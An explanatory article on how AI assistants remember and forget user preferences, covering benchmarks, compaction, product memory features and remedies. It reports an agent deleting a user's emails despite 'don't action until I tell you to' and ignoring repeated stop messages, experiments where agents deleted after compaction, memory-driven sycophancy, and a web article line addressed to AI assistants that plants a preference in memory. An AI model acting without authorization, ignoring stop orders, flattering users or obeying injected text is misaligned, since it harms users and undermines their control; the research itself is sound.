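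A model can score higher than these figures. If a person gives their usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, their answers to two surveys will match only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Still, GPT-6 Astra's 73.2% looks better next to these figures than next to a perfect score. The surveys' questions differed from JARVIS-Bench's, though, so nobody knows how consistent JARVIS-Bench's participants were.

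Park and colleagues also found that what people say about themselves can help much in predicting their answers. In a later revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 60.4% of the survey answers from demographic facts such as age and region, about the same as always choosing the most common answer. Given a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other surveys, it predicted 72.8%. The same material did not improve its predictions of people's behavior in games played for money.

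An assistant needs to think of a user's preferences unprompted, but JARVIS-Bench doesn't test this because each survey question asks about a preference directly. PrefEval showed how different these two abilities can be, so a model that scores 55% on JARVIS-Bench could do much worse when the user only asks for a restaurant near the station.

### When to offer help

JARVIS-Bench also tests whether models can tell when a person would welcome help. Participants had marked such moments in their logs and given their reasons. The test uses 254 real events with photographs from 15 participants, who had wanted help at 111 of them. For each event, ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families received the earlier history and predicted whether the person wanted help and why.

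The designers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of the model's offers that were wanted with the share of wanted help that it offered. An assistant that offered help every time would score 60.8%. The best model working from text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 70.5% over all the events, but four of the ten models did no better than 60.8%. When the models saw photographs of the events instead of descriptions, six of them scored below 60.8%.

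The models were worse at giving reasons, which matched the participant's own 39.6% of the time at best. Everyday use would also be harder than the test, because the test includes only days when the participant wanted help at least once. Participants wanted help at about 5% of all the real events, so if an assistant offered help as often as these models did, most of its offers would be unwanted. Every model had the whole earlier history, so the test doesn't show whether a longer record improves the timing of offers.

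### From one part of life to another

A user's taste in films might say something about their taste in restaurants. To test for such connections, the designers removed every event from one area of life and asked the questions about that area again. They did this with five models and averaged the three GPT-5 sizes. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Events removed | GPT-5 models | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
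|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | −12.8 | −15.5 | −10.5 |
| Work and study | −6.8 | −10.8 | −7.5 |
| Food | −6.0 | −6.2 | −3.5 |
| Daily routine | −0.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

Performance on leisure questions dropped the most when the leisure events were removed, so the rest of the log was a poor substitute for them. This is evidence against the designers' claim that leisure is the dominant source of transfer between areas. Transfer is more plausible for daily routine, where models did almost as well without any record of when the person woke, napped or went to bed. They could probably infer much of that from meal times and working hours.

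Questions that span several areas were the hardest. Even with the persona and the survey summary, GPT-6 Astra answered only 67.1% of them correctly.

### Records of real conversations

JARVIS-Bench's participants logged their lives for a study, and most people will never give an assistant such a record. Two smaller datasets contain real long-term conversations. Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025), in *REALTALK*, recruited ten young Americans, paired each of them with two partners, and had them exchange messages for about three weeks. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, collected 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion app that they were already using for their own purposes. The three designs compare as follows:

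| Study | Record | Source of the right answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS-Bench | 28–44 days of daily events | The participants' own survey answers | About half the events are synthetic |
| REALTALK | 16–21 days of chat between people | Annotators who read the chats | Participants had instructions on how to chat |
| RealCompanion | 36–120 days of chat with an AI companion | Models, with checks by people | Two people sent or received 73% of the messages |

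Only JARVIS-Bench asked the participants themselves what was true of them. REALTALK's 728 questions are about what people said in their chats, so an outsider can check the answers. On questions that required combining several days of chat, GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time with the full conversation of about 17,000 tokens, and 26.6% with a short, human-written list of the main events, because the list left out needed details. But when models had to imitate a participant's next message, seeing more of the conversation did not clearly help.

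RealCompanion reports that in a random sample of ordinary chat, only 3.4% of people's messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When one did, the farthest message it needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. An input limited to 8,000 tokens would have contained the needed message 10.9% of the time, one of 128,000 tokens 45.3% of the time, and one of a million tokens always. A model could still have missed the message when it was in the input. Chats with a companion may need the past less often than requests for advice do.

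Recognizing those rare messages was very hard. Behnam and colleagues gave a model each message with the three before it and asked whether a good reply needed anything from further back. The model identified 6 of the 40 messages that needed older context and wrongly flagged 40 others. Seeing more of the past also made the model that wrote the replies more likely to bring it up when it was irrelevant. It never did so when it saw only the new message, but did so 60.8% of the time when it also saw ten earlier messages that nobody had selected for relevance.

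## Failures of memory in assistants people use

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the text the model received, but a person who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to recommend a restaurant doesn't have that control. The app may send the model the whole chat or a summary of it, and it may add many notes from earlier chats or none. If a user wrote "I don't eat meat" in the spring and the assistant later recommends a steakhouse, the user can seldom tell whether the model never received the remark or received it and failed to use it.

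### What the assistants keep

ChatGPT continually updates a broad summary of what it considers relevant about the user, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. An older version keeps a list of separate notes instead. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it searches the chat history only when it predicts that doing so will improve a reply. The summary in the settings may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so users can't conclude from it that ChatGPT has no record of something. The list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to save anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

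Claude writes notes during a chat and sorts them by topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can read, edit and delete every topic in the settings. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats on request, and it links to the ones it used. The notes replaced an earlier system that summarized chats once a day. In August 2026, Anthropic was telling users how to restore anything Claude seemed to have forgotten during the switch.

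Gemini can use past chats and standing instructions that users save, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that also lets Gemini use data from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. A user's emails and photos often far exceed a million tokens (Venkatachary, *Building Personal Intelligence*, 2026), so Google's software selects and condenses material for each request. According to Google, removing a fact can require the user to both delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app that contains it, because either could supply it again.

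These features carry information between chats, but within one long chat the main risk is compaction. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that Claude summarizes earlier messages when a chat approaches the context limit, if the user has a paid plan and code execution switched on. The limit is one million tokens for the newest models, so few everyday chats will reach it. Long tasks in Claude Cowork, where Claude works more independently, may trigger compaction sooner, and Claude Sonnet 5 compacts at 500,000 tokens in Cowork. Claude can still access the full history, but it has to look for any detail the summary left out.

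Developers use compaction to save space, and Anthropic's *Compaction* also recommends it for countering context rot, because it replaces "stale content" with a summary. But an old instruction, such as "ask me before you delete anything," can still apply.

### Four causes of the same steakhouse

| Failure | What happened to "I don't eat meat" | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Never saved | The assistant made no note of it, so a new chat starts without it | The saved notes or summary |
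| Lost in compaction | A summary of the long chat left it out | Whether the assistant can list the instructions given in this chat |
| Present but ignored | It was in the model's input, but the reply didn't take it into account | Whether the assistant can state the user's diet |
| Remembered but wrongly applied | The assistant mixed it up with the tastes of the user's brother, who loves steak | The sources under the reply, if the app shows them |

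These checks are imperfect because even if the model correctly answers "What do I eat?", the remark may still have been missing from the input when it chose the steakhouse. ChatGPT doesn't search the history for every reply, so a direct question about diet could trigger a search that the restaurant request did not.

Google acknowledges a fault very close to the worked case. A user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later it suggests a steakhouse again. Venkatachary classes this as an overlooked correction and adds that it happens more with ambiguous prompts. Gemini may have ignored the correction, never saved it, or not received it because the selection software left it out.

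### Left out on purpose

Some facts are missing from an assistant's memory because the company chose not to store them. By default, Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, religion or politics, so it normally wouldn't carry a user's allergy into the next chat unless the user turned on a setting for sensitive topics. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive. A user who dismissed that notice when it appeared for another subject might later mention an allergy and assume Claude had saved it.

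*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. It found personal data, as European privacy law defines it, in 28% of the entries and psychological insights about the user in 52%. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 84% were directly grounded in what users had told it. But the analysis started from what ChatGPT had saved, so it can't show how often ChatGPT failed to save something that mattered.

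### An instruction lost in an inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model act on a person's own computer. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue said that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue sent three messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer.

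In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) wrote for Fortune that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The OECD's account fits the published screenshot better, because one command shown there excludes recent emails and those on a list to keep from deletion.

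Yue's own explanation is incomplete. Yue had tried to remove all the instructions that told the agent to be proactive, but told another user on X that some might have remained (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, since Yue sent them after compaction. The agent may not have processed new messages until it had finished its current run of commands.

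In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect in a similar situation. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under the same instruction. After 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that told it to go on but did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

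The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In those 13, the agent ignored an instruction that was present, but the owner of the inbox would see no difference between these deletions and the others.

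The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it has no control group in which the agent received the "continue" message with its full history intact, so some of the 30 failures might have happened even with that history. The 100 sessions also were not fully independent trials, because they came from 20 random seeds with five different continuation messages each.

### How much compaction drops

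Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 standing instructions of various kinds into histories of about 100,000 tokens or more. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Summaries of shorter histories kept more, around 90% for some models at 10,000 tokens. Marking an instruction as important helped, but not enough. In one comparison, it raised retention from 9% to 22%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries there kept 81% of the 269 requirements that users had stated. The average conceals a large difference between kinds of requirement:

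| Kind of requirement | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Features the program should have | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what each group counted. Wang and colleagues left out the task itself, which summaries usually preserve, while feature requests were the largest category in the real coding sessions. But even instructions about what to leave alone survived about 63% of the time in those sessions. The real sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models. Wang and colleagues also built their chat histories by joining more than a hundred separate conversations on similar topics, so an instruction from the first one could easily look obsolete. The real sessions are probably the better guide for someone who uses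 a leading assistant, though there are only 44 of them, all about code.

Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, even though its prompt asked for constraints that should persist, and the tenth omitted about two. The number of rules missing per summary ranged from 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference may explain some of the increase over time, if the models that lost more rules also compacted more often. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the number of compactions had no measurable effect on how well they did the tasks, so someone who looked only at the finished program would have had no reason to suspect that rules were missing.

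Other methods save space by discarding part of what the model has computed about earlier text, without writing a summary. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested several of these methods on 100 artificial conversations in which a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy while asking about the weather or a shopping list. When the methods could keep only a fifth of the conversation, none kept the allergy. One of them, H2O, ranked the relevant blocks in the top half, between 16th and 59th out of 161, but it reserved most of its space for the opening and the most recent text, which left about seven places for everything else.

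When the user asked about the allergy, the assistant asked for the information again, which at least showed the user that it was missing. If the user had asked for a painkiller without mentioning allergies, nothing would have prompted the assistant to ask about them.

### Gemini chats that forget early

Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, collected complaints about the one-million-token window that Google advertises for its Pro and Ultra plans. One user on X claimed that Gemini could take in a huge file with the first message but then remembered only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. That would be less than 2% of the advertised window. Users on Reddit had raised the problem a month earlier, and some reported that AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, gave them the full window. Google had not replied when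 the article appeared in June 2026.

The 16,000-token figure is one user's estimate. The complaints are consistent with an app that sends only recent messages, an app that summarizes older ones, or a model that receives everything but fails to use some of it. Running the same long conversation with the same model in the app and in AI Studio, then asking both for a fact from the beginning, could narrow down the cause. If only the app repeatedly failed to give the fact, the app probably did not send that text to the model.

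Reports like these and Yue's show that a failure happens but not how often, because few people post about a restaurant list that was fine, and nobody outside the companies knows how many similar requests went well. Google's own list of faults gives no rates either.

### Memory applied where it doesn't belong

Google also warns about the opposite problem, in which Gemini overuses or misreads what it knows about a user. Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or recommend heavy metal concerts because the user once bought tickets for a brother. It might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course only because of a son. Gemini may conclude that the parent loves golf.

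*ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) gives examples from personal use. Grush ran a pretend stock portfolio with an assistant and made clear that it was for fun. Almost six months later, Grush asked about real investments, and the assistant reported how much one of the pretend stocks had gained, as if the investment were real. On another occasion, Gemini brought a fictional country from an old writing project into an unrelated new one.

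Part of the cause may be that the software retrieves too many notes. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant to the request, and that models then gave those notes too much weight. A reminder helped in PrefEval and RealPref, but it could make this problem worse.

Memory can also make a model more likely to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measured how much agreement rose when models received either a memory profile of the user or the user's past conversations:

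| Model | With a memory profile | With past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% | +12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% | +2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16% | +4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | no significant change | +25% |

GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, was the only one that showed no such increase. Artificial conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement in some models, so part of the effect may come from any added context. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and traced much of it to the step that turns chats into notes. A plausible reason is that notes leave out qualifications. For example, the note "Thinks red meat is healthy" omits the doubts that the user expressed in the same chat.

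A seemingly harmless preference can also do damage. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios, including choices such as term or whole life insurance, and changed only what the memory contained. A stored preference for short answers led models to leave out information that the decision depended on, without telling the user. In one version, the preference came from a web article that the user asked the model to summarize in two lines. The article contained a line addressed to AI assistants that planted the preference, which the model could then save in its own notes.

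### What users want from memory

People don't always want an assistant to use stored information about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, with some answers drawing on their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they judged heavier personalization less favourably. Automatic judges chose the personalized answers more often than the users did. This is a reason for caution about RealPref's awareness marks, which reward replies for mentioning the user's preference.

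Interviews suggest that users differ in what they expect from an assistant's memory. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, many of whom had an incomplete idea of how memory works. The participants wanted to review, correct and delete what an assistant keeps, and to see how it uses the information. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion wanted it to ask before using a memory. Another cared more about marking memories as outdated, and a third felt more immersed when the companion remembered things unprompted. These samples are too small to show how common each preference is.

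### How far to rely on it

A request often depends on several preferences at once. The restaurant may have to be near the station, quiet, cheap, free of meat and open late. If an assistant applies each of five preferences 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it honours all five in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59% of its answers. The result changes quickly with the rate for each preference:

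| Each preference applied | All five honoured |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

These figures assume that the failures are independent. If the app sometimes loads no notes at all, the failures happen at the same time, and the 90% in the first row could hold for all five preferences together. If the failures never coincided, all five would be honoured only half the time. Users seldom know whether the failures coincide, so they can't conclude from one honoured preference that the other four will be honoured too.

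A run of good answers is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An assistant that breaks a preference 5% of the time still has about a one-in-five chance of following it 30 times in a row, and by then most people will have stopped checking. Yue's weeks of success were even weaker evidence, because they came from an inbox too small to trigger compaction and so didn't test its effects.

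The harm from a memory lapse depends on what the assistant forgets. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes a liking for Sichuan food, which may or may not influence an order, from vegetarianism, which the assistant must always respect. A vegetarian who receives a list of steakhouses will usually notice and ask again. A user with a nut allergy may not notice the lapse, because restaurant names don't show which dishes contain nuts. An assistant that is 99% reliable has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 relevant requests, which is a minor nuisance when it forgets a taste but far too high a risk for a serious allergy.

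Privacy rules also make it harder for an assistant to account for an allergy. Claude doesn't save health topics by default, and Google designed Gemini to avoid proactive assumptions about health, although a clearly stated allergy may not count as an assumption. A user with an allergy is therefore safer repeating it in every request where it matters and checking the ingredients with the restaurant.

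A standing prohibition such as "don't delete anything until I tell you to" carries another risk, because the agent may break it before the user sees anything to correct. Repeating the instruction reduced unauthorized deletions in Wang and colleagues' experiment but didn't eliminate them. It is safer not to give the agent permission to delete, since that restriction doesn't depend on the model's memory.

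## Trials of remedies

Whether a remedy works can help show what caused the failure. If a reminder alone stops an assistant from recommending steakhouses, the remark about meat must already have been in the model's input. If the assistant improves only when someone removes unrelated chats, those chats were probably contributing to the failure. Most remedies change several things at once, so what a trial shows about the cause depends on what it compared.

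### Selecting what the model reads

An app can shorten a long history by keeping only the newest part or by searching it for relevant passages. In October 2026, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared both methods with reading everything. They used 100 artificial medical histories based on real hospital records, with an average of about 30 admissions and 35,000 tokens each. Four small open models answered questions such as why doctors had paused a patient's blood thinner. The models read either the full history or at most 7,000 tokens from it. These are their scores on the questions that the history could answer:

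| Model | Full history | Retrieved passages and facts | Newest admissions only | Newest only, evidence 0–2 admissions back | Newest only, evidence 21 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 65.8% | 40.8% | 83.8% | 36.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% | 65.4% | 44.5% | 83.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.1% | 54.1% | 35.2% | 70.3% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0% | 66.9% | 56.9% | 91.9% | 53.8% |

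About six average admissions fit into 7,000 tokens, so the newest-only input rarely contained evidence from 21 or more admissions back. The models still got 32% to 54% of the questions whose evidence lay that far back right, presumably through medical knowledge, lucky guesses or lenient grading. With retrieval, their best scores on these questions were 50% to 63%. A much shorter input did not make up for the missing evidence, which agrees with Arjmandi's finding that GPT-5.5 coped with filler but not with deleted facts.

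The four models averaged 63.1% with retrieval and 44.8% with the full history, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. Mistral 7B gave a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions with the full history, and Qwen3-8B's context window was too small for many of the histories. The other two models could fit every history in their context windows, and retrieval raised their scores by only about 2 points. Retrieval helped these two more on trap questions, which assumed something the history didn't support. GLM-4-9B handled 12% of these correctly with the full history and 31% with retrieval.

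A question about a blood thinner usually names the drug, so a search can find the right passage. A request for a restaurant near the station contains far fewer clues about which past chats are relevant. The search may return a chat about a delayed train and another about a birthday dinner, but rank a question about settling the stomach after a burger too low to include. Without that question, even a very capable model cannot infer the preference it implies.

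Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, built a test with many hints of this kind. Their simulated users mostly reveal preferences while doing something else, such as asking for help with an email that happens to mention their eating habits. Each multiple-choice question has four reasonable replies, of which one suits the user. In November 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, compared several kinds of memory on the test's 5,000 questions, with histories of up to 32,000 tokens:

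| What the model received with the question | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 26.6% |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0% | 39.1% |
| A summary of the history | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| Notes written for this request | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% |

Here the full history clearly beat retrieval, so the same search method can be adequate for named facts but poor for hints. Qwen3.5-397B scored 44.6% without any history, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it could probably infer some of the answers from the options alone.

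Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, give an example in which a user asks for an indulgent dessert. Three memory systems respected the user's needs when the user had said "I'm lactose intolerant and avoid dairy entirely". All three failed when the user had only remarked that a salad suited their dietary needs and the other dishes didn't. Ke and colleagues attribute the difference to words shared with the request, but the plain statement shares no words with the request either, and dairy is just closer to dessert in meaning. They show only two such examples, which don't establish how common the problem is.

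In Lu and colleagues' comparison, a second, smaller model trained for the task writes the notes. It reads the history together with the request and lists inferences about the user, with the evidence for each, the situations where it applies, and whether it still holds. For the restaurant request, a note might read "Avoids red meat; complaints in March and April; own meals only; current". When the note-writer received an unrelated question instead of the user's request, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to about 40%. Selecting for the request therefore helps if a model works out what the request depends on, instead of looking for text that resembles it. The labels for evidence, scope and status added less than 2 points over plain notes.

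With this method, the main model doesn't have to read the history, but the note-writer has to reread it for every new request. Giving the main model the full history makes its input longer and didn't help on every test. Qwen3.5-397B's multiple-choice accuracy rose by 12 points, but its score for free replies fell slightly, from 0.256 to 0.227. With the notes, the free-reply score was 0.326. The full history may have helped with multiple choice because the options prompted the model to look for the right preference.

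### Keeping an explicit record

If a user gives up meat in spring and starts eating it again in September, the history contains several statements about their diet, and only the last is still true. Guo and Guo (2026) tested a remedy for this problem in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, using computer permissions, where a program can work out the right answer. In their remedy, software keeps a record of the current state and updates it after each event, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the state from the whole log.

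In these logs, the security office outranks access administration, which outranks the operations console. A source can overturn a decision made at its own rank or below, but not one made by a higher-ranking source. A short example for one service, called kestrel, works like this:

| New event | Record afterwards |
|---|---|
| Access administration lets kestrel write to a folder | Allowed, by access administration |
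| The operations console withdraws permission | Allowed, by access administration (the console ranks too low) |
| The security office withdraws permission | Not allowed, by the security office |
| The security office confirms permission again | Allowed, by the security office |

A model can decide whether kestrel may write to the folder by reading one line of the record. If it has the log instead, it must find four events among hundreds and apply them in order. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy with the full log fell from 83% after eight events to 48% after 256, where guessing would give 50%.

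Guo and Guo then built the record automatically. A model read one event at a time and put its details into fixed fields, which it did correctly for 35,743 of 35,744 events. Ordinary code applied the rule about ranks. These are the results after 256 events:

| What the model used to answer | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 64% | 73% |
| Events retrieved by matching words | 59% | 66% |
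| A record the model rewrote itself every 16 events | 50% | 60% |
| A record updated by code | 80% | 84% |
| A perfect record | 83% | 86% |

The records that Qwen2.5-14B kept for itself failed because it left things out. Only 8 of 80 final records mentioned the permission in question, although the records had room for more. Even when the model received correctly parsed events and only had to update the record, it was only 59% accurate. Showing it the log alongside a perfect record lowered its accuracy from 85% to 67%, so an app that keeps such a record should probably not add the old messages back in.

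Stronger models can handle longer logs before they need the record. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 95% on the full log at 256 events. At 1,024 events, it scored 87% on the full log and 99% on the record.

The experiment also provides evidence on the dispute over rival statements. Raising the number of events about the queried permission from 3 to 17 made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the two Qwen models tested, whereas longer logs and more events about other permissions both reduced it. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that rival codes for the same river cause most of the loss in accuracy. However, nothing in Liu's texts showed which code was right, while in these logs order and rank determine the correct answer. Events about the same permission did cause errors when Qwen2.5-14B saw only a few lines, so their effect may be hard to detect in a long log that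 is already difficult.

Keeping the record takes one model call per event, and each line of the record adds about 20 tokens to the input. For preferences, writing the update rule is harder. "I'm eating meat again" should obviously replace "I don't eat meat", but an order for one steak may not mean the preference has changed. Even the formal policy for permissions was unclear about whether confirming a permission restores it after a withdrawal. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its own version of the rule from the policy text and a description of the event format, and its answers differed from the official ones in 257 of 2,000 test histories, all because of this question.

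### Summaries and searchable notes

A model's own earlier work can also make it less accurate. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (November 2026), Cao and Xie had a small reasoning model work through a list of 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one go. It got 46.9% right overall but less than 5% of the last few. The later problems were no harder and didn't depend on the earlier ones, so the growing context is the likely cause.

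The remedy interrupts the model every 2,048 tokens and replaces its working with at most 256 tokens, from which it continues. Keeping just the last 256 tokens of the working raised the score to 74.0%. Keeping 128 tokens and adding a summary by an untrained model gave 72.9%, so before training the summary added no benefit beyond that of a shorter context. After training, the summaries raised the score to 82.2%, close to the 87.5% that the model reached when a fixed rule was used to list the problems it had finished.

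Before training, the summaries often left out how far the model had got in the list of problems. One summary read like a single, complete problem, and the model solved it and treated the whole task as finished. After training, 90% of the summaries showed which problems were done, up from 52%.

To train the summarizer, Cao and Xie first recorded how the reasoning model continued from its full working. They then rewarded summaries that left the model about as likely to continue in the same way. This training requires no correct answers. It took five to six hours on three high-end chips for one summarizer. On competition maths, the method's lead over uninterrupted reasoning reached 10 points with a budget of 128,000 tokens.

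Mittal's agents, by contrast, did worse when the software shortened their history, because their later steps depended on earlier ones. A user's preferences are more like those steps than like separate multiplications. The training reward could even favour summaries that omit preferences, because it measures only how well a summary preserves what the model would write next. While the conversation is about camping stoves, "I don't eat meat" has no effect on that.

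In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. This compression, called compaction, can lose details such as why a fix failed. Astra can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes omit. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI gave no figures comparing it with compaction.

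Searchable history should help most when the context contains a cue that something is missing. A model about to repeat a fix has a cue to search for earlier attempts. But if the notes omit the instruction "ask me before you delete anything", the model may have no cue to search for it, so the instruction can be lost in practice even though it remains in storage.

### Training a model to keep a memory

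Jiang and colleagues also used PersonaMem-v2 to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a memory. The model reads a history of up to 32,000 tokens in pieces. After each piece, it rewrites a plain-text note of at most 2,048 tokens without knowing what the user will ask later. After the last piece, it answers the user's request from the note alone. Training rewards the model when its answer suits the user, so notes that lead to good answers become more common. In one note, the model recorded that the user likes the outdoors in spring but avoids grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy.

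| Model and input | Multiple choice | Free replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on full histories | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to keep a note | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Most of the lead over GPT-5-Chat comes from training, since the small model did nearly as well when given full histories. The comparison also favours the small model because it was trained on 18,000 questions produced by the same process as the test questions, though about other users.

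The note is 16 times shorter than the full 32,000-token history, but the model must read the history once to write it. That takes up to about 46,000 tokens, including the earlier versions of the note. For a single request, reading the full history would use fewer tokens. For two requests, the note uses about 50,000 tokens and the full history 64,000, and the saving grows with every further request.

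Length was not the main difficulty for the untrained models. Jiang and colleagues report that removing unrelated chats, which cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, did not significantly improve accuracy. In figures that Ke and colleagues took from the same study, GPT-5-Chat did score about 4 points lower at the longer length, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance if all 5,000 questions were used. But even at the shorter length, it got more than half of the questions wrong. Models did especially badly when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, such as a brother's, averaging 17.5% correct.

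In September 2026, Ke and colleagues reported 62.9% at 32,000 tokens, also with Qwen3-4B. Their system stores past exchanges as lists of numbers taken from inside the model, breaks them into concepts, and links the request to exchanges that share its concepts. It turns the result into 16 artificial tokens and places them before the request. This method could connect the dessert with the remark about the salad even if they share no words.

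The paper claims an improvement of 7.7 points over the written note, but it compares the method's score on free replies with the note's score on multiple-choice questions. The note scored 60.7% on free replies, which reduces the gain to about 2 points, and different graders could account for that. Accuracy also fell to 51.9% at 128,000 tokens, so the method does not remove the effect of length. Users also cannot read or correct the 16 artificial tokens, as they could a written note.

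Newer general models have caught up with the trained note in accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B scored 56.9% with full histories in Lu and colleagues' comparison, slightly above the note's 55.2%, but it is a far larger model and needed 16 times the input. Repeatedly rewriting a note also has risks. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a successor to the test based on records of real users' activity, found that models still lost information from the middle of long histories after repeated compression. Memory made some models more likely to use personal details where they didn't belong, and others less likely.

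### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask users what they want. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) distinguishes questions that clarify, such as "Do you have any dietary needs?", from questions that confirm a choice, such as "You've had trouble with steak and burgers lately, so shall I leave out steakhouses?" Clarifying questions work even if the app has lost the whole history, but they can annoy a user who has already answered them. To ask a useful confirming question, the assistant must have noticed the user's earlier hints.

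Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a poor list of restaurants wastes two minutes of the user's time and a question takes 15 seconds. If the assistant is 70% sure that the user avoids meat, acting on that guess wastes 36 seconds on average (30% of two minutes), so it should ask. At 95%, the average falls to six seconds, and it should go ahead without asking. If the user may have a nut allergy, a mistake could do so much harm that the assistant should ask even when it is nearly certain.

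*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the choice of question. The assistant lists several possible sets of preferences, gives each a probability, and asks the one question that should best tell them apart. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats questions as burdensome but able to improve several later decisions, so it makes sense to ask about diet once and save the answer.

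An assistant that asked about preferences after every life event would usually hear that nothing had changed, because few of the events studied for HorizonBench led to a marked change in preferences. People also differ in how much they want an assistant to ask. *PrefIx* (2026) includes simulated users who want an agent to check with them before it retries a failed step, and others who want it to retry without telling them. *Vision* (2026) suggests letting people set a limit on questions, and points out that some users have no fixed preference to discover.

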